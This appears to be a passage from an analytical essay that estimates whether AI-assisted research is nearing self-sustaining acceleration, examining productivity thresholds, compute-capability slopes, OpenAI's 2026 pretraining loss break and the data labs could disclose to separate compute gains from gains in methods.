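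Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, argues that the amount of code Anthropic staff produce implies an individual gain of more than twofold. A twofold gain would amount to only 4 per cent per point. Faster engineers also raise total research effort by less than their own gain, because research also needs compute. If staff are weighted at 30 per cent of research effort, the 9 per cent figure falls to less than 3 per cent.

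But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have averaged about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising.

A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller gain. Researchers there said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If the two losses would reduce research effort equally, and doubling compute and staff together doubles that effort, these answers imply that the agents raise research effort by about 23 per cent in total. Researchers may have considered only the next three months, but the estimate is still far below a fourfold gain.

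Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating u from spending. On older data, one more index point is worth as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by AI labour's share of research spending gives u, if labs buy inputs as the cost-share rule assumes. Even at 30 per cent, AI labour would have to make up about half of research spending for u to reach the 15 per cent threshold.

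Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on AI labour's share of the budget. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The share may therefore already be substantial, although OpenAI's own costs are probably well below list prices.

### What a different slope would change

The slope of 6.5 comes from a regression of the index on log compute across models, apparently without a date term, so it may include some of the effect of better methods. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the compute coefficient from the Llama families was about a quarter lower than the one from a single line fitted to all models. Reducing 6.5 by the same proportion gives about 5.

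Cunningham and colleagues' formula seems to make acceleration harder when the slope is lower, since 1/5 is 20 per cent. But they take threefold algorithmic progress from another study, so changing the slope does not change their estimate of progress. If progress is instead whatever compute does not explain, a lower slope also means that methods improved faster in the past. The threshold is then

growth of research inputs ÷ points a year from better methods = ln 3/(14 − k ln 4.5)

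with research inputs tripling each year, training compute growing 4.5-fold and the index rising by 14 points. The table compares the two ways of calculating the threshold.

| Points per unit of log compute | Points a year from methods | Implied yearly progress in methods | Threshold with progress as the residual | Threshold with progress fixed at threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8.7 | 12-fold | 13% | 29% |
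| 5 | 6.5 | 3.7-fold | 17% | 20% |
| 6.5 | 4.2 | 1.9-fold | 26% | 15% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.3-fold | 56% | 12.5% |

A higher slope lowers the threshold when progress is fixed, because each improvement in methods becomes more valuable. When progress is the residual, a higher slope raises the threshold, because it also means that labs got less improvement from their past research. At a slope of 6.5, the same research inputs produced only 1.9-fold progress a year, so AI has to raise research productivity by 26 per cent per point to sustain an acceleration.

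Cunningham and colleagues get 15 per cent because their inputs are slightly inconsistent. With a slope of 6.5, threefold progress and 4.5-fold compute growth, the index should have risen by about 17 points a year instead of 14. Their threefold figure comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pre-training up to 2023.

They also cite Ho's later estimate of tenfold progress a year for all of training. Using it with a slope of 6.5 would have reversed their conclusion, because the threshold would be 7 per cent, below their rough estimate of 9. But the index would then have risen by about 25 points a year. For tenfold progress to fit a rise of 14 points, the slope has to be about 3.7, which gives a threshold of 13 per cent, above their estimate.

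As long as the figures are consistent, the threshold would fall to 9 per cent only if the slope were close to 1. Uncertainty about the slope therefore does not overturn Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion for the period they studied, but it does affect estimates of how close AI research was to a self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation also assumes that research inputs caused the past improvement in methods. If larger training runs caused some of it, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher than calculated.

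### Why did progress speed up in 2026?

OpenAI's pre-training results improved much faster in 2026 than before. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of its base models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

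Measurement error could explain part of the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Toby Ord has raised this concern and that OpenAI's test sample is small, but its writer doubts that this explains the result. A change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also distort the early figures, though it would not by itself explain a break in 2026.

If the acceleration is real, forecasts depend on its cause. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to AI doing research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests more specifically that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved those problems in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it previously couldn't. If so, the loss would fall quickly until OpenAI had caught up, and more slowly after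 that. If AI research labour were the main cause, the faster pace could continue or increase. A cap on training compute would have prevented much of the improvement if larger runs caused it, but less if better methods did.

The losses alone cannot settle this, because OpenAI did not publish the models' training compute. They don't even show how much effective compute grew, because that depends on the unavoidable minimum loss, which OpenAI does not know for its test data. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer's loss above the minimum shrinks with compute at an exponent of about 0.093. If this held for OpenAI's models, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would require 6 times the effective compute if the minimum were zero, about 100 times if it were 0.5, and 860 times if it were 0.6.

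Loss also leaves out post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902 but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A regression that counted only pre-training compute would attribute that 22-point gain to better methods, although some of it came from additional compute.

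At Anthropic, AI doing research may have played a larger part. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI research labour probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Larger models may explain part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that it fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a line of larger models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This fit requires guessing which of the chart's unnamed models belong to the Mythos line.

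METR's recent trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year. If training compute still grew 4.5-fold a year and research inputs threefold, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a slope of 6.5 would be 6 per cent. If both grew tenfold, the threshold would be 16 per cent. The same rise in capability can therefore imply a threshold below or above the rough 9 per cent estimate, depending on inputs that Anthropic has not disclosed.

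### Data that could split the gains

The most basic missing figure is each model's training compute, split into pre-training and post-training. Outsiders have few reliable figures after 2024. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less, but an upper limit does not show how fast compute grew from one model to the next. Labs would also have to count the compute used to train any teacher models and generate synthetic data.

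Labs could separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods by retraining an old recipe at several sizes. For example, a lab might find that its 2025 recipe would need 100 times the 2025 model's compute to match the loss of a 2026 model. If the 2026 model used only 20 times the 2025 model's compute, better methods would account for the remaining factor of five.

Better training data may account for part of that factor. A lab could check by combining old and new recipes with old and new private data, as Patel and Han did with public data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). It would have to compare benchmark scores rather than loss, because changing the training text can affect the loss on a particular test.

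Comparing labs requires a shared test. Microsoft showed this is possible by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data with the same tokeniser. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If both companies also disclosed their training compute, outsiders could see whether one used more compute or had better methods.

To estimate how much AI research labour contributed, forecasters also need each lab's yearly spending on researchers, experiments and AI used for research. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish these figures with an index of input prices, because compute prices fall while wages do not. They also suggest a randomised trial of how much research productivity rises when researchers get a more capable model, because spending alone would not show what the AI labour achieved. A lab could run one before a general release by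 giving the new model to some teams a few weeks before the others, with equal compute budgets.
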